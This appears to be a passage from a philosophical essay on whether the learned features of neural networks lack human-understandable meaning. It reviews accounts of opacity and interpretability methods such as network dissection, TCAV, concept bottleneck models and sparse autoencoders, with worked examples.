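The formula alone does not determine what X is. If X is the position of a weight on a spring, γ reflects the friction and ω how fast the weight oscillates. X could also be the concentration of a chemical relative to its usual level, or the size of a population, smoothed into a continuous curve. The meanings of γ and ω depend on what a scientist decides X stands for.

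The other is a network that computes the exclusive-or function, whose output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A lamp on a staircase with a switch at each end can work like this, so that the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. One set of weights that does the job is:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 - 1)
y  = h1 - 2*h2

x1  x2    h1  h2    y
0   0     0   0     0
1   0     1   0     1
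0   1     1   0     1
1   1     2   1     0
```

Someone who knows about the lamp can say what x₁, x₂ and y mean. According to Boge, this does not give meaning to the weights, which are just numbers that training adjusts. He concludes that people interpret a network entirely through how they have conceptualised its input and output. He adds that even in ordinary statistics, the parameters usually have a clear meaning, such as the most probable value.

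With so small a network, this is not quite convincing. Anyone can see that h₁ counts the switches that are up and that h₂ is 1 only when both are, so the hidden units seem to acquire meanings along with the inputs. But the example supports Boge in another way. If someone doubles both weights in h₁ and halves the weight that h₁ has in the output, the lamp behaves exactly as before. So the size of those weights does not record any fact about the lamp, whereas a change in γ would make the swings die away faster or slower, which an observer could measure. A network with quite different hidden units would also do:

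y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Here one unit detects that only the first switch is up, and the other detects that only the second is up. Someone who knew everything about the lamp still could not tell which of these networks she had, or what its hidden units stood for. She would have to examine the units, which is easy with two and very hard with thousands.

A referee of Boge's paper objected that researchers can do this. In image networks, they match particular units to edges or hues, and there is a large technical literature on making such features explicit. On this view, a trained network may contain an internal model of the patterns in its data, and people could learn from that model fairly directly.

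Boge replied that a model is a tool conscious agents use to gain knowledge, and he doubts that networks are such agents. He argued that unless scientists construct the supposed internal model, it "is literally nowhere". In his view, talk of an internal model is a metaphor for the fact that interpreting a network in the right way can suggest new models to scientists.

This reply depends on a definition of "model", and a reader can accept it without giving up the referee's main point. When Cammarata and colleagues established that a unit in InceptionV1 responds to curves, they learned what the unit records, whether or not the network had a model of curves beforehand. The reply does support the more modest claim that in a network the feature comes first, and people have to add the meaning through research that may fail.

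### A test with three kinds of transparency

If missing meaning is a separate problem, a person who has every other kind of knowledge about a program should still be able to face it. Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* and distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that can be used to check this. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. Creel argues that a user can have any one of these without the others. For example, studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal that cosmic rays had corrupted the data of a telescope on a balloon.

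Run transparency is the kind of transparency that is easiest to have without meaning. An engineer could log every number a network computes for one photograph and confirm that the hardware worked, but the log would still give only the value of each unit. Knowing the training data can provide clues to meaning, and Creel counts these as run transparency too. When Google researchers generated images that a network would classify as dumbbells, the images also contained arms, which suggested that most of the training photographs had shown people lifting dumbbells. The researchers inferred this by recognising the arms, so people again supplied the concept.

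Structural transparency is similar, at least if it means knowing how the parts of the code carry out the computation. Creel says that with the weights and the input, a person could trace the response of every unit in a smaller network and predict the classification. That person would, in that sense, know how the code realises the algorithm, but without further analysis would not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each unit contributed.

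Functional transparency is less straightforward, because a machine-learning system involves two algorithms. One adjusts the weights during training. Engineers can know it completely, and it is the same whether the network sorts dogs or loans. The other is the rule that training produces, and Creel thinks people usually lack transparency about it. In the lender example, people could know that the system adds up three numbers from an embedding, and know the full formulas behind those numbers. If an algorithm is an abstract mathematical object, as Creel says, they would then know the algorithm completely but might still have no idea what the numbers record. But Creel's own example of functional transparency, LIME, sets a different standard. This post-hoc method explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it. It might report that sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue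 pointed to flu, which is useful to a doctor because she knows what a headache is. If functional transparency requires terms people understand, as in this example, nobody can have it in full while the meaning of the features is unknown.

An opponent could therefore classify missing meaning as a failure of functional transparency, which is already on Creel's list. But that category would then contain two kinds of ignorance, not knowing the rule and not knowing what its terms are about. The lender's sum shows that a person could learn the rule and still not know what its terms are about. Creel comes close to this distinction when she attributes part of the remaining opacity of complex systems to a difference in kind, as well as in scale, between the factors that influence a machine's classifications and those that people give as reasons.

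### The argument from full disclosure

Taken together, these accounts support an argument that none of them gives in quite this form:

1. A person could in principle know every weight in a network, the data and procedure of its training, and every number that it computes for a case, and have the skill and time to go through them all.
2. That person could still be unable to say what fact about the case some learned feature records. **(Opponents deny this premise.)**
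3. If she could, then missing meaning is not a form of secrecy, lack of skill or excessive size.
4. People sometimes need to know what a feature records, for instance to judge whether it is a good reason for a decision.
5. So missing meaning is a problem of its own, which disclosure, training and time do not solve by themselves.

Premise 4 is deliberately modest. People can use a program without knowing how it works inside, and Crooked Timber points out that physicists kept using Monte Carlo simulations, which work by repeated random sampling, even though these were inscrutable in practice. Ratti thinks opaque representations are an obstacle only to a narrow set of scientific goals, which limits the importance of the conclusion without refuting it. Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* instead traces each of two kinds of opacity to a single property of the networks themselves.

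Premise 2 is true if it means only that the weights do not come with labels. The team that studied InceptionV1 had all the weights and was still puzzled at first by the high-low frequency detectors. But the team solved the puzzle with more work, so an opponent can reply that such cases show only a lack of time, and premise 1 already grants the person unlimited time. To answer this, defenders need a stronger version of the premise, on which some features would remain meaningless to people however long they studied them.

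Laplace's demon could list every possible photograph that raises a unit's value above some level. If those photographs had something in common that people have a word for, or could learn to recognise, the demon could tell people what it was, and patient research might find it too. If they had no such thing in common, the demon would know exactly when the unit responds but could offer people only the list. More computing power would not help in that case, because the obstacle would be the range of concepts that people have or can acquire. Humphreys, Alvarado and Boge make a good case that features outside that range are possible. Whether real networks rely on them is an empirical question, and the stronger version of premise 2 depends on the answer.

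## Views on which missing meaning is not the main difficulty

Someone can accept that networks may rely on features nobody can name and still think this is a side issue. Some writers say models are hard to understand mainly because they contain so many rules that depend on one another. Others blame the organisations that run these systems and keep outsiders from questioning them. Still others say that for many purposes nobody needs to know what the features mean.

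### Too many rules to follow

Secret decisions and decisions only experts can follow are much older than machine learning. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) kept both in their revision of Burrell's list of the forms of opacity, but argued that two other properties, inscrutability and nonintuitiveness, set machine-learning models apart. Inscrutability is their term for complexity, meaning that the rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection".

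They judge a model's complexity by whether a person can work out in her head what output a given input would produce, or at least how the output would change if one input changed. This is easiest when the model is linear (equal steps in an input produce equal steps in the output), monotonic (the output never reverses direction as an input rises), continuous (the output never jumps) and low-dimensional (the model has few inputs).

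In 1980 the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described a real credit scorecard that breaks all four conditions. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months got 39 points. Those who had lived there for 6 months to 1 year 5 months got 30, and those who had lived there for 1 year 6 months to 3 years 5 months got 27. Applicants didn't get back to 39 points until they had lived there for seven and a half years. The time someone has lived at an address has as clear a meaning as any feature could, so the difficulty here is entirely in the rule.

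A model's rules can remain nonintuitive even after they are simplified. Selbst and Barocas discuss a model of pneumonia patients in which Rich Caruana and colleagues found that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. Doctors could see what had gone wrong because asthma patients watch their breathing, so they reach hospital sooner and get more attention there. If the model had instead linked survival to skin cancer, doctors could have read the rule just as easily but would not have known whether to discard it. People can also find a wrong explanation intuitive. In another well-known case, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and either version would have been convincing.

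The paper mentions missing meaning only in a footnote, where it acknowledges that inscrutability is a broader concept and can involve features with no ready semantic meaning. It leaves such features out because its subject is credit and similar fields, where experts usually handcraft the features. It does not argue that missing meaning reduces to complexity.

Søgaard separates two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how its parameters resulted from the training data. He then takes five properties that other authors have blamed for opacity and adds each to a model that everyone considers transparent, such as a small decision tree (a short series of if-then questions). If the model becomes opaque, the property is a sufficient cause of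 opacity.

| Property | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Calculates with continuous values | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Effects are not proportional to inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Parameters have no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Learns from small batches in some order | No | Yes, unless the order cannot affect the result |

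His example for size is a classifier of film reviews. If a short review contains four positive words and two negative ones, anyone can see why the classifier called it positive. As reviews get longer, the lists of words that matter become too long for people to hold in mind, even if each word works independently of the others. The classifier's training can still be easy to follow, because in the simple model he uses, each weight is a statistic that someone could compute from the data. Incrementality, by contrast, can make even a network with only two parameters training-opaque, because both values may depend on the order in which thousands of examples arrived, and developers do not usually record that order.

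Instrumentality matters most here because it is close to what Boge calls what-opacity. Søgaard compares hidden units to compound quantities in physics, such as mass (volume times density) and momentum (mass times velocity). Nobody finds a small model opaque because it uses mass. If a unit combines too many inputs for anyone to grasp, he thinks the number of inputs is to blame, which is a matter of size. He proposes as a bold hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque, although he says he cannot prove that size is the only cause.

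Mass is a convenient example because people already have a word for it. The two invented lenders are a fairer test, since one adds up plainly worded facts and the other three numbers from an embedding.

Suppose the first lender's sum has a million terms, each with its own weight. Reading one term per second without sleep would take eleven and a half days. If no term is worth more than 0.001 points and the applicant missed the pass mark by 20 points, at least 20,000 terms contributed to the shortfall. Selbst and Barocas point out that in such cases a full list of reasons is useless and a short one is arbitrary. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, would call this model intelligible, because people can inspect any part of it, but not fathomable, because they cannot take it in all at once. The terms' names still help a good deal, though, because a clerk could add up the terms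 that concern rent and tell the applicant that rent lowered her score by 12 points.

The second lender's formula might be:

score = 50 + 8e₁ − 5e₂ + 2e₃

An applicant with the values 1.5, 3 and −1 scores 50 + 12 − 15 − 2 = 45. If the pass mark is 50, she would have passed if her e₂ had been 2 instead of 3. The formula is linear, monotonic and continuous, has three inputs, and is simple enough for a schoolchild to calculate. By the standard of mental simulation, people understand it completely. But no clerk could group its terms by subject, and the formula cannot be simplified further.

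Søgaard could answer that something must have computed the three numbers. If a large network did, that network is part of the model, so the model is not small. If a short formula computed them from named facts, say e₂ = rent share × number of credit cards, then anyone could read off what e₂ is. It might still be unclear why that product should predict default, but this is nonintuitiveness. I think he is at least right that when the original inputs have names, a feature will seldom lack meaning unless a long computation produced it.

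A feature can have meaning even when the computation behind it is long. The temperature of a gas depends on the motion of more molecules than anyone could list, yet people understand what a temperature reading means. The curve unit 3b:379 depends on a great many weights, yet "curve" describes it fairly well. In both cases, people had or found a concept that sums up the computation without shortening it.

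Søgaard treats explaining a network as a kind of summarising, in which shorter accounts are usually less faithful, as with a half-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings*. On this view, "curve" is a very short but mostly faithful summary. He therefore disagrees with Humphreys less than it first seems. The size of a network explains why people need a summary, but it does not guarantee that they have the words for a good one.

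Søgaard also argues that networks are less opaque than people. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. A new patient with bushy eyebrows suspects that they influenced Mary's diagnosis. Nobody can print out what happened in Mary's brain, whereas every step of a network's calculation is available. Networks are less opaque in that respect, but a medical board could test Mary by giving her matched cases with and without bushy eyebrows, because the patient could say what he suspected. If the suspect feature had no name, the board would not know which cases to match.

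### Power over the system

Kroll thinks the complaint about black boxes is a category error, because it blames a tool for what its owners have done. Kroll argues that whoever decided to use a system had reasons for judging it good enough, so at least one party understands it in the way that matters, and no system is wholly inscrutable. If the people it affects cannot learn those reasons, the cause, in this view, is the balance of power between them and the system's controllers.

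He uses terms from logic to distinguish two ways of understanding a system. *Intensional* understanding means knowing what the designers wanted the system to do, how they made it do that, and why they chose this way over others. Aircraft engineers, for instance, begin with properties that must always hold. One is that moving a cockpit control moves the matching surface on the plane. To ensure this, they may require several actuators, so that one can fail safely. A reviewer can check that requirement and ask who set it and which alternatives the team rejected.

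*Extensional* understanding of a system comes from its inputs, its outputs, and their effects on people. Kroll's example is ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a risk score that informs bail decisions in the United States. Without knowing how the software worked, the journalists compared its scores with later arrests and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

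Kroll concedes that design information generally does not reach the people who need it for a review, and that audits are not guaranteed to uncover a system's mechanism. He also concedes that some developers apply a learning program to data without considering what the result should capture, and that understanding their systems may then take careful experiments or new data. He still considers the inscrutability of such systems a choice, and he calls it malpractice to use inadequate technology.

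This is persuasive as an account of responsibility. A lender that chooses to put an embedding into its credit score should answer for it. But choosing a feature does not give it a meaning. A new owner of the lender with full authority, complete design records and staff who hide nothing would face no imbalance of power, and would still not know what e₂ means.

In one of Kroll's examples, a credit model learns that borrowers in better clothes tend to have higher incomes. He says reviewers should reject such a model, since nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. As with Felten's sock colour, they can object only if they know the model uses clothing. If an embedding hides this, the experiments Kroll recommends could expose it, for instance by changing the clothes in otherwise identical applications, but only if someone thinks to test clothing. The COMPAS audit did not have this problem,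 because race was an obvious thing to check.

Good performance also does not show that a decision rests on acceptable grounds. Selbst and Barocas argue that accuracy alone is not an adequate justification, because matters such as fairness also count in law. Kroll largely shares this concern and wants engineers to build human values into their requirements. However, a requirement such as "do not penalise irrelevant facts" is much easier to write than to verify when nobody can say which facts the features record.

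### Aims that do not need the meaning

Humphreys worried that machines' representations would push scientists away from the centre of science. Ratti replies that scientists can lose control for one purpose and keep it for another. He adapts two conditions for control from a debate about autonomous weapons. *Tracking* requires a tool's behaviour to conform to standards that the field accepts. *Tracing* requires at least one scientist to be able to follow how the tool works using the field's own methods. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

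In cancer genomics, biologists often want a mechanism, an account of which entities in a cell act on which others and how these activities fit together. To get one from a machine-learning model, they would have to match its parts to biological entities, and the relations between its parts to the organisation of the mechanism. Models tend to perform better with more features, but more features make the matching harder. Ratti, who studied this with López-Rubio, considers the matching impossible, so here opacity does reduce scientists' control. But biologists also want to sort tumours into molecular classes. For this, they can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements, without having to translate its features into biology.

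Ratti adds that people decide a great deal about a model whatever its features are like. One such decision is how to score a tumour classifier. Its precision P is the share of cases it flags that really are tumours, and its recall R is the share of real tumours that it flags. A common measure combines the two:

Fβ = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

Suppose that one classifier has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and another has the reverse. With β = 2, which favours recall, their Fβ scores are 0.64 and 0.82. With β = 0.5, the scores are swapped. Which classifier is better depends on whether a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, and people have to decide that. Choosing β gives a team real control over which errors to tolerate, but the team can choose it well without knowing what the features record.

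The contrast between explaining and classifying is also less clear than it looks. Ratti's first example of lost control is itself a classification task, in which a network sorted scans into cancer and non-cancer using stray non-medical information. Comparing its results with laboratory tests would expose the fault only if some of the scans lacked that information, for example because they came from another hospital. The argument therefore supports doing without the meaning of features only when scientists have an independent and sufficiently varied check. Ratti also cautions that tools that classify well but explain badly may lead biologists to value classification more, so the tools partly determine the aims by which people judge them.

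Alex John London made a related argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), which Ratti cites. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and theories that seemed to explain a treatment have often turned out to be wrong. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, verifying that a method gives accurate results can matter more than explaining how it produces them. This is a good argument against demanding explanations everywhere, but it relies heavily on the test resembling later use. Someone who knows what a feature records can better predict where the two will differ.

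Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, also thinks philosophers exaggerate the harm, but he does not rely on testing. He says success on test data usually falls short of what scientific disciplines count as justification, but scientists can use a network to find an idea and then justify it in some other way.

In one of his cases, mathematicians suspected that the geometric properties of knots (closed loops in space) were linked to their algebraic properties, which include a number called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric properties. It was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance, so some relationship very probably existed. They then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input and found that its predictions depended mostly on three of them. From these they defined a new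 property, the natural slope, and conjectured how it relates to the signature. A proof of the conjecture would not rely on the network's accuracy, so the network's opacity could not weaken it.

The inputs in this case already had meaning for the mathematicians, so when the analysis picked out three quantities, they knew what these were and could write a conjecture about them. With three unnamed numbers, they would have known that a relationship existed but not what to try to prove. Duede's defence also does not cover a bank that refuses a loan because of a network's output. The output is then the basis of the decision, and he accepts that people in such settings will mostly need to be able to interpret the network.

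Zerilli argues that people can often judge whether an automated decision is justified from roughly the kind of explanation they give for one another's decisions, as long as it lets them track the system's behaviour. People usually explain decisions by citing beliefs and desires rather than by describing brains. They say, for example, that a judge gave a light sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He applies it to chess computers too, since it is much easier to predict a program's next move by treating it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win than by studying its circuits. For Zerilli, an explanation of this kind does not have to be complete or follow the network's actual calculations, although he allows that deeper explanations are sometimes necessary.

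Zerilli's approach removes the need to describe every weight or find a meaning for each hidden unit, but it still requires some meaning, because a belief has to be about something. The judge's reason can be challenged because it concerns remorse, and the victim might say that the offender showed none. In chess, the board and the rules give beliefs their content. When a loan is refused, someone could say that the system "believed" the applicant's income was unstable, provided that the explanation matches how the system behaves when incomes vary. But if the decision depended on e₂ and nobody knows what e₂ records, nobody can say what the system believed.

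### What decision-makers owe

Testing can show that a system is right in most cases, but a person it refuses is affected only by the decision in her own case. In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl argue that people who make decisions about others owe them duties of consideration. Decision-makers should form a proper view of the relevant facts and respond to those facts properly. Opaque systems make this hard, which Grant, Behrends and Basl regard as a weighty but not necessarily decisive reason against using them.

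A parole board might use a risk score that has been right nine times out of ten, which is good evidence that the next score will be right. But if the board cannot tell whether a prisoner's score reflects his conduct or the district he grew up in, it is hard for its members to claim that they considered *him*. More testing would make them surer of the score's overall accuracy, but it would not show them what his score reflects. The argument also applies to complexity, since a sum of a million named facts could also prevent the board from weighing a case. It is therefore a reply to the view that testing is enough, but it does not by itself show that missing meaning is a separate problem.

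Selbst and Barocas offer decision-makers another way to justify a model when its rules make no intuitive sense. They argue that developers should document which values and constraints shaped the project, how these affected the model, and how people use its output. A lender would have to record, for instance, whether it set out to minimise defaults or maximise profit, and whether loan officers review borderline applicants. It could publish this record as an impact statement, like the environmental impact statements that American law requires, or keep it private until a court or regulator asks for it.

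Selbst and Barocas illustrate the benefit of proper records with a hypothetical lender that uses social media data. The data predict default reliably, though nobody can see why, and the model rejects black applicants at a disproportionate rate. The applicants sue, and when the lead engineer is asked what social media has to do with credit, she can only reply that "the data says so". With proper records, she might show that her team had tested the model with and without the data and found that including them reduced the racial disparity. Or she might show that more intuitive features would have worked as well but were too expensive to measure. Selbst and Barocas do not claim that either answer must satisfy a court, and they find the one about cost harder to assess.

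A team could run the same comparison on an embedding without knowing what its numbers represent, so documentation can also help justify the use of inscrutable features. But it justifies them only as a policy for applicants in general. A woman whose e₂ was too high would learn that the embedding makes the lender's decisions fairer on average, but not what information about her it contained or whether that information was correct. Selbst and Barocas expect good documentation to reduce the number of models that can't be judged this way, but not to eliminate them.

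## Whether learned features can be put into human concepts

The woman whose e₂ was too high would get a better answer if somebody worked out what e₂ records. Alvarado and Humphreys suspect that nobody will ever do this for some learned features, whereas Søgaard's account suggests that people only lack a good enough summary. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 show that people can sometimes supply such a summary, but a team took months to study ten of these detectors. A large language model computes thousands of numbers at every layer for every word it processes, so since about 2017 researchers have looked for faster ways to assign meanings to features.

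*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes interpretation as translating what a model has learned into language that people understand. It distinguishes verifying a learned concept from discovering one. A researcher who already suspects that a network has learned a certain concept can usually check this quite easily, but finding out what a network has learned is harder without such a suspicion.

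Learned features may also not stand for anything, in which case there would be nothing to put into human concepts. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* contrasts linear regression, where nearly every variable stands for something people observed, with the lattice gas automaton, which simulates a fluid by updating points on a grid in discrete steps. The large-scale patterns on the grid resemble real flows, but the details of the grid don't describe the fluid. The paper argues that deep networks are more like the automaton, because there is no good *general* reason to believe that their units and weights stand for individual aspects of the thing modelled. There could still be good reasons in particular cases, and the methods below are attempts to provide them.

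### Concepts that people supply

Network dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares units with a large collection of images in which people had marked and named objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, the program marks the places where its value is among the highest 0.5 percent across the whole collection. It then measures how well these places overlap with the regions that people marked for a concept, such as "lamp":

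IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region)

The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest ratio, if that ratio is above 0.04. This threshold is low. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels and lamps cover 1,000, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough, because 77 is 0.04 of the 1,923 pixels that are in either set. Some mismatch is expected when only a unit's highest values count, but a reader who sees the name "lamp" would expect a closer match than this.

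A control experiment suggests that the names reflect something about the network. Bau's team mixed a layer's units by a random rotation, producing new units that carry the same information in different combinations. Far fewer of the mixed units matched a concept, so training had to some extent lined up individual units with things people have words for. However, the method can only give a unit a name already in the collection, so it would have given the high-low frequency detectors no name or a wrong one.

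Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), published by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues in 2018, does not require a concept to have its own unit. To test whether stripes matter to a classifier's "zebra" score, researchers collect pictures of stripes and some random pictures, and fit a straight boundary that separates the two groups by the values in one layer. The direction perpendicular to that boundary, v, is the concept activation vector. For each zebra photograph, they then calculate how the score h would change if the layer's values moved slightly in that direction:

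S = ∇h · v

If the gradient ∇h is (0.6, −0.2) and v is (0.8, 0.6), their dot product S is 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36, so more "stripes" would raise the score. The TCAV result is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Because a boundary can be found even between two sets of random pictures, the team repeated the procedure with many random sets and kept only concepts whose results differed reliably from chance.

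Kim's team also tried the method on a network that graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The network tended to rate mild cases as moderate, and TCAV showed that its score for "mild" was sensitive to small bleeds and aneurysms, which doctors associate with the moderate grade. A doctor can use that finding. A bank could test e₂ in the same way, but only if it already suspected a concept such as irregular pay and had examples of applicants with and without it. TCAV also counts only the sign of S, so a concept that barely affects the score can get the same figure as one that dominates it.

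Concept bottleneck models avoid the search for human concepts in learned features because people choose the concepts before training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one part of a model to predict named concepts from the input and a second part to predict the answer from those concepts alone. For knee X-rays, the model predicted the severity of arthritis from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Its accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks. If the model wrongly reported a bone spur, a doctor could correct that value and the predicted severity would change accordingly.

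Even here, the names can mislead. The first network usually passes on a probability instead of a yes or no, and the decimals can carry other information. If it learned to output 0.91 for spurs in older patients and 0.93 in younger ones, the second part could recover the patient's age group from a number labelled "bone spur". Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this kind of leakage. Rounding to yes or no prevents most of it but can reduce accuracy, particularly if the list of concepts omits something relevant to the prediction.

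### Three features in two dimensions

All of these methods begin with a list of concepts. A method that discovers features has to begin with the numbers in the network, and units like the one that responds to cats and cars make that difficult. Researchers call such units *polysemantic*. One explanation for them is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

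x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where x is the list of values in the layer, the f's are the directions, and the a's are the strengths of the features, nearly all of which are zero for any given input.

Suppose that a lender's network has only two units but keeps track of three facts about an applicant: a missed payment (a), a recent move (b) and a joint account (c). It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

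f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2), f₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The first unit then has the value a − (b + c)/2 and the second has the value 0.87(b − c), so neither has a simple name. To read a fact back, a later layer can multiply the two values by the numbers in that fact's direction, add the products, and set negative totals to zero:

```
facts (a, b, c)     units            readings
(1, 0, 0)           (1, 0)           1,   0,   0
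(0, 1, 0)           (-0.5, 0.87)     0,   1,   0
(1, 1, 0)           (0.5, 0.87)      0.5, 0.5, 0
(1, 1, 1)           (0, 0)           0,   0,   0
```

The readings are perfect when one fact is present and too weak when two are. When all three are present, the facts cancel out completely, so the arrangement works only if they seldom occur together. Thousands of units can hold a great many nearly perpendicular directions, with much less interference.

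In the earlier example of credit use and rent share, anyone who knew the formulas for the two units could recover both facts exactly. Knowing the directions isn't enough here, because f₁ + f₂ + f₃ is zero, so the strengths (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) give the same two values. An observer who picks (1, 1, 0) is assuming that few features are present at once.

Not every polysemantic unit is a sign of superposition. Heap, Lawson and colleagues point out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) that superposition is a property of a whole layer, and that a single unit can respond to several unrelated things for incidental reasons, even in a network that has learned nothing.

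### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to undo superposition. It has two steps. The encoder turns the layer's values x into a much longer list z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

The W's and b's are numbers that training sets, and σ is a function, such as the rectifier, that turns many values into zero. Each entry of z is a *latent*, and each row of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent. Training minimises

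L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term penalises the use of many latents, or large ones. In the example above, suppose the decoder has found the three correct directions and x is (1, 0). The latents (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both rebuild x perfectly, but their penalties are λ and 4λ, so training favours the first. Some versions penalise the number of non-zero latents rather than their size. TopK autoencoders instead keep the largest few latents and set the rest to zero.

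This is nearly the objective function that Olshausen and Field minimised with patches of photographs in 1996, and like theirs, it contains no term for meaning. Researchers hope that directions that permit short descriptions will also be ones people have words for. Early results were encouraging. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found latents in a small language model that responded to DNA sequences and to legal terminology, and in 2024 a team at Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model.

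The autoencoder computes latents, whereas features, as defined here, are quantities that the model itself uses. A good label for a latent is therefore not, by itself, evidence of how the model reaches its decisions. Much of the research since 2025 has been about whether latents match features.

### How latents get their labels

Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents, too many to label by hand, for a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Usually a program collects passages in which a latent is active, and a language model writes a short description of what they have in common. To score the description, a language model uses it in a separate prompt to judge whether the latent was really active on the words marked in other passages. Heap and colleagues used this test, called "fuzzing". The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly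 chosen correctly marked passage ranks above a randomly chosen incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Heap's team tested whether such scores distinguish a trained language model from one that has learned nothing. They took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and made versions with random weights in place of the trained ones. Then they trained autoencoders on the layers of the trained and randomised models, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label and score 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. The only scores near chance came from a control in which the same word received a new random code every time it appeared. In the smallest models, the randomised networks scored lower than the trained ones.

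One possible explanation is that the structure was already in the text. If x is a sum of a few features and a layer multiplies it by any matrix W, the result is

Wx = a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂) + … + aₘ(Wfₘ)

Heap and colleagues hypothesize that even random weights can preserve a sparse combination of features, because the weights change the features' directions but not their strengths. They also find some signs that random networks add sparseness of their own.

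The labels for the random networks may well be correct. Latents there tended to respond to a single word or a few words, and "responds to the word *serendipitous*" can be an accurate description. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, but the scores did not reflect this difference. A high score is evidence that people can say when a latent is active, but not that training produced the latent or that the model uses it.

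Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. One version kept the decoder's directions at their random starting values throughout training, and another did the same with the encoder's weights. A third let each decoder direction move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point. On the main measures, the restricted autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for the labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out given concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's answers.

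The third version is less random than it sounds. A similarity of 0.8 allows a rotation of 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction r is almost always nearly perpendicular to the direction f of a real feature, so the decoder can move from r to 0.8r + 0.6f, which contains a good deal of f. But this doesn't explain why labels also scored well in the versions with frozen parts. The encoder can learn to respond to a recognisable kind of text even when the direction attached to it is arbitrary, and a label describes only when the latent responds.

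### Whether there is one correct list

The true features of a real network are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data with known features. They created 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each example, and gave each autoencoder the same number of latents as there were features. These conditions are close to ideal for the method, because the data were built to have superposition.

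When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder found 99.9 percent of them. Another widely used design, BatchTopK, accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the data but found only 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as the researchers believe they are in real models, TopK found 43 percent and the other three designs found between 7 and 9 percent, although all four accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. This matters for decisions about individuals, because a rare fact may decide an unusual case.

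Autoencoders trained on the same model can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders of 131,000 latents on the same data from the same model, changing only the random starting values, and found that only about 30 percent of the latents recurred. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues tested whether there is a complete list of basic features for autoencoders to find. They moved latents from a large autoencoder into a smaller one and found that some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had missed some features. They then trained another autoencoder on the decoder directions of the larger one. It split a latent for Einstein into latents for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so the larger autoencoder's latents were not basic units.

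The latents can still be meaningful despite this. "Einstein" and "famous German scientist" can both be true of one passage, just as "poodle" and "dog" can both be true of one animal. People have no single correct list of concepts for dividing up the world, and it would be odd to demand one of a network. The difficulty is in explaining what a decision depended on. If a model treated texts about Einstein differently, an explanation that cites Einstein would suggest a different complaint from one that cites Germany, and the autoencoder's loss does not determine which explanation is right.

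### Whether the labels predict what the model does

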